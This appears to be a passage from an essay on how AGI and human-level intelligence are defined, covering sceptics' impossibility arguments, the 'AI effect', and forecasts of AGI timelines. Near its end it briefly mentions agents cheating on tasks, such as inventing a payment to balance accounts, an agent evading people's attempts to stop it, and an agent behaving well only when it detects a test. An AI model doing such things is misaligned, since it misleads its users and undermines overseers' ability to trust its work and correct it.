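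Feser is right that a performance definition cannot settle whether performance is enough, so another medal for a model will not persuade anyone who doubts that it is. But a miner can tell gold from pyrite because gold is nearly four times as dense, and Feser offers no equivalent test for intelligence. He says that better programs only produce "a more convincing simulation", and that we already know this because computers handle symbols by their physical form, not their meaning. This is Searle's premise, which Chen and colleagues would dispute, so Feser begs the question too.

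Feser also compares AI to stage magic, which remains a trick however good it gets. Stage magic is a trick because the assistant has not really been sawn in half, but some simulations produce the real thing, like the phone that simulates a calculator. His comparison gives no independent reason to think intelligence is more like the magic trick than the calculator.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that nobody fully knows how minds work, but engineers know that language models work by predicting tokens, which explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but wants evidence of behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for. No computer program could meet this standard or the Lovelace Test, because a program's mechanism accounts for everything it does, and people would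 also stop meeting them once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of such competence. In one comparison, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as people did, but were confident where people hesitated because there was little evidence. Their objection is better than Feser's or Vannacci's because it implies that models will fail in situations where people don't.

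Some of their evidence has quickly become outdated. They played down AI's mathematics as correct proofs of isolated, sometimes obscure problems, months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how agents cope with unfamiliar environments, also rose steeply during 2026. Reliability is a separate matter, because a model whose best results are very good can still be unreliable.

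### Would an ordinary person pass?

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) reject comparing AI with individual humans altogether, because they consider human intelligence social, embodied and collective. Their definition and the others set quite different requirements for a person.

| Source | What general or human-level intelligence requires | Would an ordinary person meet it? |
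|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Exact enough predictions to replace people in complex tasks | No, if "exact" means as reliable as a proof |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Behaving as people do, slightly more often than chance | Yes, since people set the standard |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth across cognitive tasks | Yes, but not at their expert level |
| Feser | Forming concepts and propositions, and reasoning with them | Yes |
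| Vannacci | Behaviour that no known mechanism fully explains | Yes, until somebody explains the brain |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable competence in new situations, with goals of one's own | Mostly |
| Rodriguez Louro and Rodger | Social, embodied and collective intelligence | Only as part of a group |

Chen told Johnson that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. That is a fair demand for equal treatment, and it rules out Landgrebe and Smith's standard, which most drivers would fail. But people and models fail at different things. Someone who couldn't answer any olympiad question can start a new job and be good at it six months later, because her experience at work changes her. As Franceschelli and Musolesi noted, what happens to an AI agent in one episode does not change the underlying model. A definition based on breadth needs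 some way to weigh this ability to learn against olympiad medals, and Chen and colleagues don't give one.

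## How the arguments have held up, compared

Impossibility arguments differ in how they define their key term, and in whether they name a failure that an observer could look for.

| Argument | Key term | Kind of definition | Predicted failure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace (1843), extended to all machines | Originate | Process | Machines will find no truths that people don't already know | Wrong: AI has proved open conjectures |
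| Lucas (1961) | Mind | Performance | A consistent machine will not prove its own Gödel sentence | True, but no obstacle to proving the Riemann hypothesis |
| Dreyfus (1965) | Intelligent behaviour | Performance | Digital computers will not handle everyday language or varied patterns | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about digital computers |
| Searle (1980) | Understanding | Inner state | None | Untouched |
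| Penrose (1989, 1994) | Understanding | Performance | A long enough interrogation will expose the computer | Unsettled, because he gave no length |
| Purves and colleagues (2015) | Moral reasons | Process or inner state | None | Untouched |
| Bender and Koller (2020) | Meaning | Link to a speaker's intent | Models trained only on text will fail at simple sums | Wrong before they presented the paper |
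| Véliz (2021) | Moral agency | Inner state | Good reasons will not persuade an algorithm | Wrong if persuasion means a changed answer, untouched if it means a feeling |
| Landgrebe and Smith (2023) | AGI | Process | No machine will master language | Wrong, if fluent conversation counts as mastery |
| Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) | Human-like cognition | Performance | Trained systems will not do even slightly better than chance at behaving like people | Wrong for choosing the next word |
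| Mirzadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2024–25) | Reasoning | Process | Models will fail on altered problems and larger puzzles | Some failures gone from the best models, others still present in 2026 tests |
| Cropley (2025) | Creativity | Performance | Language models will not reach a professional standard | Open, though the formula behind it is unsound |
| Højer (2025) | Reasoning | Leans towards inner state | None | Untouched |
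| Feser (2026) | Intelligence | Process | None | Untouched |
| Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) | Creativity | Performance, plus inner state for "being" creative | Current agents will not invent a new style or geometry | Open, with no agreed test |
| Keshet (2026) | Choice | Inner state | A model cannot reconcile its conflicting moral judgements | Open |

### Untouched, refuted and half right

Searle, Purves, Højer and Feser did not predict that machines would fail at any task, so progress in AI is not evidence for or against their arguments. The same is true of the parts of Véliz's and Keshet's arguments that concern feeling and intrinsic meaning. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) describes supporters of machine creativity who judge the work and sceptics who look instead at the programmers and the algorithm, so better work will not persuade those sceptics.

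Machines can now do most of the specific things that critics said they would fail at. They learned to do Bender and Koller's sums first, and their fluent conversation has made Landgrebe and Smith's claim about language hard to defend.

Dreyfus was right about one method, but his claims about machines in general were wrong. Several of the mathematical arguments similarly start from a correct result and draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. Lucas used a true theorem about formal systems, and van Rooij and colleagues correctly showed that no fast method can learn every pattern. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who argued that there is no universal intelligence from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats all others on every possible problem. This doesn't rule out AI, because a program could still outperform people in every situation that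 a person will ever meet.

Some arguments don't fit these groups well. Penrose's claim is about performance, so it should be easy to refute, but without a time limit on the interrogation it is nearly as hard to refute as Searle's. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning isn't clearly about performance, process or inner states. The Apple researchers mostly made no claim about future machines.

### The AI effect

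Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of the AI effect. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good draughts or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as abilities that people used to gauge intelligence until machines surpassed humans at them. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, add Turing's imitation game, which stopped being the gold standard once language models could effectively pass it. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, GPT-4.5's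 success at the game in 2025 barely made the news.

Theorem proving was on the 2011 list of discarded signs, but by 2026 people were treating a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the clearest sign of very advanced AI. So when people seem to have abandoned a standard, they may only have made it harder to meet.

These examples also don't show that any particular person changed their mind, since the people who admired chess in 1950 may not be the people who dismissed it in 1997. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) points out that Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected in 1949. They already thought chess was unimpressive, because it is bound by rules, decades before a computer played it well.

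Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran experiments at Stanford to test whether reading about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of these, such as using logic and language, while the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. About 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human.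 Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher but, to the researchers' surprise, did not rate logic or language lower.

People placed more value on what machines lack but did not place less on what machines can do, so the result matches only half of what McCorduck described. They were also rating what makes someone human rather than what makes something intelligent.

*Moving the Goal Posts* reports a similar shift in judgements of art. After ChatGPT's release, contributors to Reddit art forums and reviewers on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. Other changes in those years might also explain the shift, so the researchers ran an experiment. People who first judged an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to such criteria when they then judged a human-made one.

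### Learning from a test that machines pass

Dropping a test can be an honest response to learning something about it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. People have to learn chess, and a strong player must have done so using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. The same inference fails for a machine whose designers supplied the skill. Many researchers in the 1970s thought that a chess champion would need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, as human champions do. Deep Blue reached that level without most of them, and building it taught researchers little about human thought.

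Chollet also discusses OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

The defence that a task turned out not to need intelligence works here because there was evidence apart from the victories. Deep Blue could only play chess, and OpenAI Five was easy to confuse. Without such evidence, a critic could use this defence to dismiss any success. It is also weaker when one system passes many different tests, because it would be a strange coincidence if the same language model had found shortcuts for programming, translation and theorem proving.

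### When is it fair to change the standard?

A change of standard deserves more trust if somebody stated the new standard, or the definition behind it, before a machine's success discredited the old one. Otherwise a critic can pick whatever the latest machine does badly. People should also be able to meet the new standard, since it is supposed to describe an ability they have. Finally, there should be some evidence against the old test besides the fact that a machine passed it.

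Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. A machine is given a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. According to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the designers thought the task required common sense and that statistical language models could not do it. By 2019 such models were getting more than 90 per cent right. Researchers then made a larger set of sentences, called WinoGrande, and filtered out those whose wording gave the answer away.

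| Change of standard | Stated before the success? | Do people meet it? | Other evidence against the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chess to conversation | Yes, by Turing's critics in 1949 | Yes | Deep Blue could do nothing else |
| From Winograd sentences to filtered ones | No | Yes | Wording gave away some answers |
| From the first ARC-AGI to later versions | Yes, in Chollet's 2019 definition | Yes, as a group | o3 did well on the first version and scored 3 per cent on the second |
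| From checked proofs to proofs that mathematicians can grasp | As an aim of mathematics, but not as the meaning of "proof" | Not always | None |
| From good answers to behaviour that no known mechanism explains | A similar rule appeared in the 2001 Lovelace Test | Only until somebody explains the brain | None |

The qualification "as a group" matters because a single person could miss many of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it.

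*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* argued in January 2025, a month after o3's high score on the first ARC-AGI, that o3 was not AGI and that the field needed a new benchmark. The benchmark it proposed follows the spirit of Chollet's older definition, and a machine could pass it, so the paper is not as clear a case of the AI effect as its timing and argument suggest. Systems would face tasks in ten worlds that they knew nothing about in advance, and nobody would test a system twice in the same world. Whether people would do well depends on which worlds the testers choose.

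Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a proof or an artwork still separates people from AI. They also ask whether people would have to change the standard again if AI met this one. They deserve credit for stating the standard in advance, but some people they would call creative could not meet it. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with correct formulas and often gave no account of how he had found them.

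It also matters who changes the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes an audit of who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. It also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a performance-based definition. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other readers might reach different verdicts, but the audit's questions are good. Companies have a financial stake in the answers. Scientific American reports that under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

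### The same faults among enthusiasts

Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years was about thirty years too early. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* notes that the strongest chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level. In 1965 Simon made a broader forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 machines still could not beat the world chess champion or clean a hotel room.

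Simon gave a date for his prediction, so everyone could see that he was wrong, whereas no failure can refute an enthusiast's claim that machines will do everything *one day*.

Enthusiasts can also be too easily impressed. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read intelligence into a simple program's behaviour. It is named after a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, which imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's remarks into questions. Gonçalves calls the AI effect its "conceptual dual", and finds both in a report Turing wrote in 1948. Turing thought that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not.

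Sometimes the field's own vocabulary is ambiguous. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words that have both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one. A speaker can benefit from the everyday sense, then claim to have meant only the technical one when somebody objects. One example is "reasoning", which in an influential paper by Jason Wei and colleagues amounts to producing intermediate text before giving an answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but they wrote in their title that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

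This resembles equivocation, except that different people can encounter the two senses of the term. An investor may read only the title, while a researcher reads the definition. LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers responsible even if no one intends to mislead, because the misunderstanding is foreseeable.

The complaint is old. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a new computer to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be "conscious of its existence". In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

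Technical terms can also favor one side of a dispute. In their list of literal replacements, LaCroix and colleagues change "hallucination" to "output divergence from training distribution". Yet elsewhere they explain that a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence *given* its training distribution, which is almost the opposite. Their replacement for "introspection" states that a model does not access its own internal states. That claim needs to be tested by experiment, and writing it into a definition only hides the disagreement.

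### Sorting and scoring famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a way to assess sceptics and enthusiasts alike. They sorted predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as a date for human-level AI
- scenarios, which say what will follow if something else happens
- plans, which say that a certain method will achieve a goal
- claims about problems facing the field, including impossibility arguments

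They also listed six kinds of support: causal models, models that only extend a trend, comparisons with similar cases, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

They then looked for testable predictions, even where the original author had made none. From Lucas they drew the prediction that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. From Searle they drew three: that philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning might help people design better AI, that programs built from hand-labelled symbols would not succeed, and that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to pass the Turing test than one using ordinary computers. In 2014 they judged the first two of these three correct and thought it was too early to judge the third.

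The prediction about hand-labelled symbols has held up well. The one about philosophical progress seems to have been scored too generously, since larger networks and more text contributed much more to language models than philosophy did. The prediction about brain-like components now looks wrong, because the models that passed run on ordinary digital chips. Searle might not have accepted any of these predictions as his own, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that authors may disown predictions inferred this way.

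Their most consistent finding was overconfidence. In a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 gave a timeline for AI. The dates were widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future, as Simon's did in 1965.

Armstrong and colleagues also checked the forecasts for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published ten years earlier. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements and found them true or weakly true 42 per cent of the time. That is impressive for such specific forecasts, but Kurzweil scored much higher in reviews he commissioned himself (102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147). Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more attention than his personal judgement. More generally, they thought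 explicit models predicted better than experts' intuitions.

They warned that no model works well for problems that need a new idea, and asked, as an example, how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. The proof surprised forecasters when it came.

### A sample of famous arguments

The table is skewed because it covers famous arguments. People remember bold claims and spectacular mistakes, and forget routine claims that proved correct, such as an engineer's claim that a certain program would never run on a certain computer. The table also leaves out limits on machines that nobody disputes. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

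The outcomes are not independent of one another either. Language models refuted Bender and Koller's claim about sums, Landgrebe and Smith's about conversation and Dreyfus's about everyday language, so one technical development accounts for much of the sceptics' poor record. The newer arguments have also had little time to be proved wrong. Keshet's is less than a year old, whereas Lovelace's remark is 183 years old.

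Some of the verdicts depend on how one reads the original argument. If Bender and Koller meant the sums only as an illustration, which is how Michael read their octopus example, then they predicted no failure and their argument belongs in the same group as Searle's.

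## What this means for reading forecasts of AI capability

A forecast that machines will match humans by a certain date means little until the forecaster says what would count as matching them. The claim that machines never will has the same problem. In one large survey, changing the wording of the question moved the forecast date by 69 years.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The pooled answers gave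 a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

An occupation seems to be just a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does. Some people may also have considered physical work only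 when asked about occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, also found that researchers expected full automation of occupations much later than of tasks, in 122 years, so the gap was not a fluke of one sample.

The form of the question mattered as well. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a certain chance of happening, and the other half gave its chance of happening within a certain number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

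| Event | Years until a 50 per cent chance | Chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 years | 30 per cent within 20 years |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 years | 10 per cent within 50 years |

The respondents were split at random into two groups, so the groups' answers about tasks should have agreed. The median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 50 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other.

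Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast with a median of 2073. That is reasonable if both questions describe the same event, but if people understood them differently, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. Adamczewski also found evidence that 2047 was reported far more widely than 2116, so many readers probably never learnt that the survey also contained a much later date.

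The survey is now mainly a record of what researchers expected in 2023. They thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, but OpenAI's model solved one in less than three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. They disagreed about what AI would be able to do, not about the meaning of a word, and the events of 2026 settled the disagreement.

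A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI in more detail. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happened, expected it by 2050. If 2050 was the date with even odds in that case, the chance of AGI by then was only about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

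In most ways this standard is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks and accepts a higher cost. Yet the experts gave a slightly later date for it than researchers in 2023 gave for high-level machine intelligence. Forecasts also depend on who answers. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

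### What would make each forecast come true?

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gave it even odds of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Digg reported in November 2026 that he had provisionally raised this to 65 per cent before 2028. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years later.

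Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, takes this to mean roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. So Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg about full AGI, although Legg's headline date is earlier.

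Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This guards well against memorised answers if nothing later leaks into the training data. A judge could check the system's theory against a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured but Newton's theory could not fully explain.

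Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text exists from before 1911 than current models train on, so the system might have too little to learn from. Success would depend on how much help the system received. Asking it to reconcile gravity with special relativity would already give away a large part of Einstein's insight. Nearly every human would also fail the test, so passing it can't be a condition for ordinary human intelligence.

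The forecasting site Metaculus has more concrete questions. To count as "general AI", one system must do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio as well as text, against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, using suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 90 per cent on average on a large set of questions from many subjects
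- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt

In early 2025, the community estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By March 2026, it had moved to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The date could move later even as language models improved because the question also requires a system to assemble a model car, which progress in language alone does not make possible.

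Even these criteria exist in more than one version. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market meant to follow the Metaculus question, also requires at least 75 per cent in every subject. A system that averages 92 per cent but scores 60 per cent in one subject would pass under the Metaculus version and fail under Manifold's.

Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general AI". Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, considered three of the question's four tests met by February 2026, leaving only a classic Atari game. But the question requires a single system to pass all four, and GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 the university entrance exam.

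Two other forecasts differ greatly in how precisely they define what they predict. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction "AGI 2027", Lee (2026) points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* makes that prediction without defining AGI.

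| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | An agent handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Before 2028 (65 per cent) |
| Hassabis, AGI | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | September 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A system outperforms leading professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
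| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers to the best human team without AI | 2027 |
| *State of AI Report*, AGI | Not defined | 2027 |

Suppose in December 2027 a company releases a system that can do ordinary office work, plan a holiday and learn a card game, but has never produced an important scientific idea and cannot control a robot. Legg's forecast would have come true, but Hassabis's would not. Metaculus's question about general AI would stay open until the system could build the car.

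If a system passed all four Metaculus tests but did badly at a week of office work, Metaculus would resolve yes, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should vote no. If a company replaced its human researchers with a system that had never played an Atari game or assembled a model car, Lifland and colleagues would be right, but both Metaculus questions would still be open.

Forecasts also differ in who decides whether the criteria have been met. Metaculus accepts a public demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. A company might therefore settle the question with a press release that people found credible. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what a majority of the panel would conclude. This is more independent, but members have to predict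 one another's opinions as well as the technology.

### "AI will never do truly original science"

A useful forecast leaves out the contested word and says what an observer will see, by when, and who decides. A sceptic who says that AI will never do truly original science might mean that it will find nothing new. That was already false by the end of 2026. The sceptic might also mean that people will always have to choose the problem, or that no machine will ever have the experience of discovery. A version that someone could check is:

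> Before 1 January 2032, no AI system will choose a question in physics, chemistry or biology and propose a previously unpublished answer that two laboratories independent of the system's developer then confirm.

People may build equipment and follow the system's instructions, but they may not suggest the question or the answer. The system may register at most ten answers a year, so that it can't propose thousands and count only the lucky guesses. Five specialists with no financial stake in AI read the full record. They decide by majority vote whether anyone broke the rules and whether the answer would have been obvious to an expert.

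Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not refute this forecast, because the result was in mathematics and Alpöge guided the search. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same month, including a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, but notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Sceptics who expect AI to keep depending on researchers in this way can accept the rewritten forecast. If a sceptic would dismiss even a confirmed answer to a question the system chose, they need to explain what else "original" requires.

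The rewritten claim drops the word "never". If no system succeeds by 2032, the sceptic wins the forecast, but one could still succeed in 2033. A success by 2032 would refute both versions, if the sceptic accepts that the test captures what "truly original" meant. The forecast also counts a modest chemical discovery the same as a new theory of gravity, although the sceptic may care only about ideas that change a whole field. Adding "important" would bring back much of the original dispute, since scientists often take decades to agree on which discoveries were important. The forecast leaves out any experience of insight, which the specialists could not find in the record anyway.

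### "AGI by 2028"

This forecast is unclear about the date as well as the event. "By 2028" may mean before the year begins or before it ends. In December 2026, the first reading leaves about 13 months and the second about 25. A version of the forecast with a deadline and a trial is:

> By 31 December 2028, one commercially available AI system will do at least 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen non-physical work tasks as well as an experienced professional, at no greater cost.

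After the developer has stopped changing the system, an independent institute draws 50 occupations from an official list and 20 recent tasks from each. A professional does the same tasks with the same materials. Employers in each occupation then compare the results without knowing which came from the machine. The system must also succeed at at least 15 of the 20 tasks in every occupation. Without that rule, it could fail every task in five occupations and still reach 900 of the 1,000 tasks.

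The forecaster also needs to give a probability. Legg gives minimal AGI a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, so a miss would be only weak evidence that he had judged the odds badly. Readers can learn more from a forecaster's record over many questions. Lee reports that the *State of AI Report* graded its previous ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and counted a prediction as correct only if all its conditions were met.

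Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good guess. These results are useful evidence about short-term forecasts of specific events, but they can't show whether "AGI" is on schedule when a leader hasn't defined it.

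The rewritten version of "AGI by 2028" leaves out physical work, which many people would include in general intelligence. It also favours work that an institute can package into separate tasks. An office manager has to notice for herself that two colleagues are each waiting for the other to order supplies, because nobody hands her that problem with a set of materials. She also gets better at the job over months. These parts of a job may partly explain why the researchers in 2023 gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Placing the system in real offices for six months would test more of them, but it would cost more and make a fair comparison harder.

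### Passing the test without having the ability

Rewriting a vague forecast to make it precise can produce a claim about the wrong thing. Once developers know which test defines success, they have a reason to train for it, and the score may rise faster than the ability it was supposed to measure.

Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) explains that GPT-4.5 achieved its 73 per cent success rate in the Turing test when it was told to adopt a carefully written personality. Models were more convincing when they acted like ordinary people than when they acted like polished assistants. Interrogators were therefore partly judging how ordinary a partner seemed, which has little to do with how well it can reason. The result is still direct evidence about whether people can recognise a machine in a short online chat, which matters a good deal for fraud.

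Testing a model on questions written after its training ended reduces the problem of memorised answers. Suppose 30 per cent of a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right but only half the others. It will score 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5), or 65 per cent, but would score only 50 per cent on new questions of the same difficulty. The need for new questions is one reason ARC-AGI has had successive versions. New questions don't help, though, if that kind of question is a poor measure of the ability being tested.

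A month of actual accounts is better evidence of whether a system can do a bookkeeper's work than an accountancy exam. But someone still has to check how the system did the work, because agents sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks, as Gray Swan found. For example, an agent might invent a payment to make the accounts balance.

Independent judges make it harder for a developer to choose a favourable test or interpret a doubtful result generously, but people can disagree about who is independent. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the outcome depended on agreement by "industry experts", and one bettor objected that such experts are biased. It would be better to choose judges whom people on both sides of the forecast accept, and to give them written criteria, before anyone knows the result.

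A test can also miss an ability that a system has. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question, includes a test on an old Atari game, but no developer is obliged to teach its best model to play it. Metaculus's estimate was October 2025 when the Manifold market opened, and later moved to October 2027. Part of such a delay may come from a lack of interest in the remaining test, so a forecaster should say what happens if nobody runs it.

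### When it matters whether a system feels anything

None of these forecasts depends on whether a machine understands in Searle's sense, and many decisions don't depend on it either. A translation agency deciding whether to replace its staff will compare quality, speed and cost, so its translators could lose their jobs to a system that doesn't understand the words in that sense.

The same is true of misuse. A scammer can use a model to imitate somebody's daughter even if the model doesn't know what a daughter is, as long as the victim believes the messages. Governments deciding how to guard against such uses should test what the models help people do.

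People could lose control of a machine that has a goal only by a performance definition. If an agent keeps finding ways around obstacles to a certain result, including people's attempts to stop it, they have a problem whether or not it feels any desire. Lifland and colleagues' automated researchers could likewise speed up AI development without feeling curious. How a system works still matters, because an agent might behave well only when it detects a test, but that is a question about process, not experience.

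Inner states matter when the decision is about the system's own welfare. Deliberately tormenting a model may be wrong even if nobody else is affected, but this objection applies only if the model can suffer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Business Standard, which reported the ban, contrasts this with the view of Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Their disagreement would remain even if a model met every criterion in the table of forecasts. Someone who is unsure can still weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent, and a ban that applies only in extreme cases restricts users very little.

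If Véliz is right, what a machine can feel affects whether it deserves blame, but not who must pay for the harm it causes or whether an engineer should switch it off.
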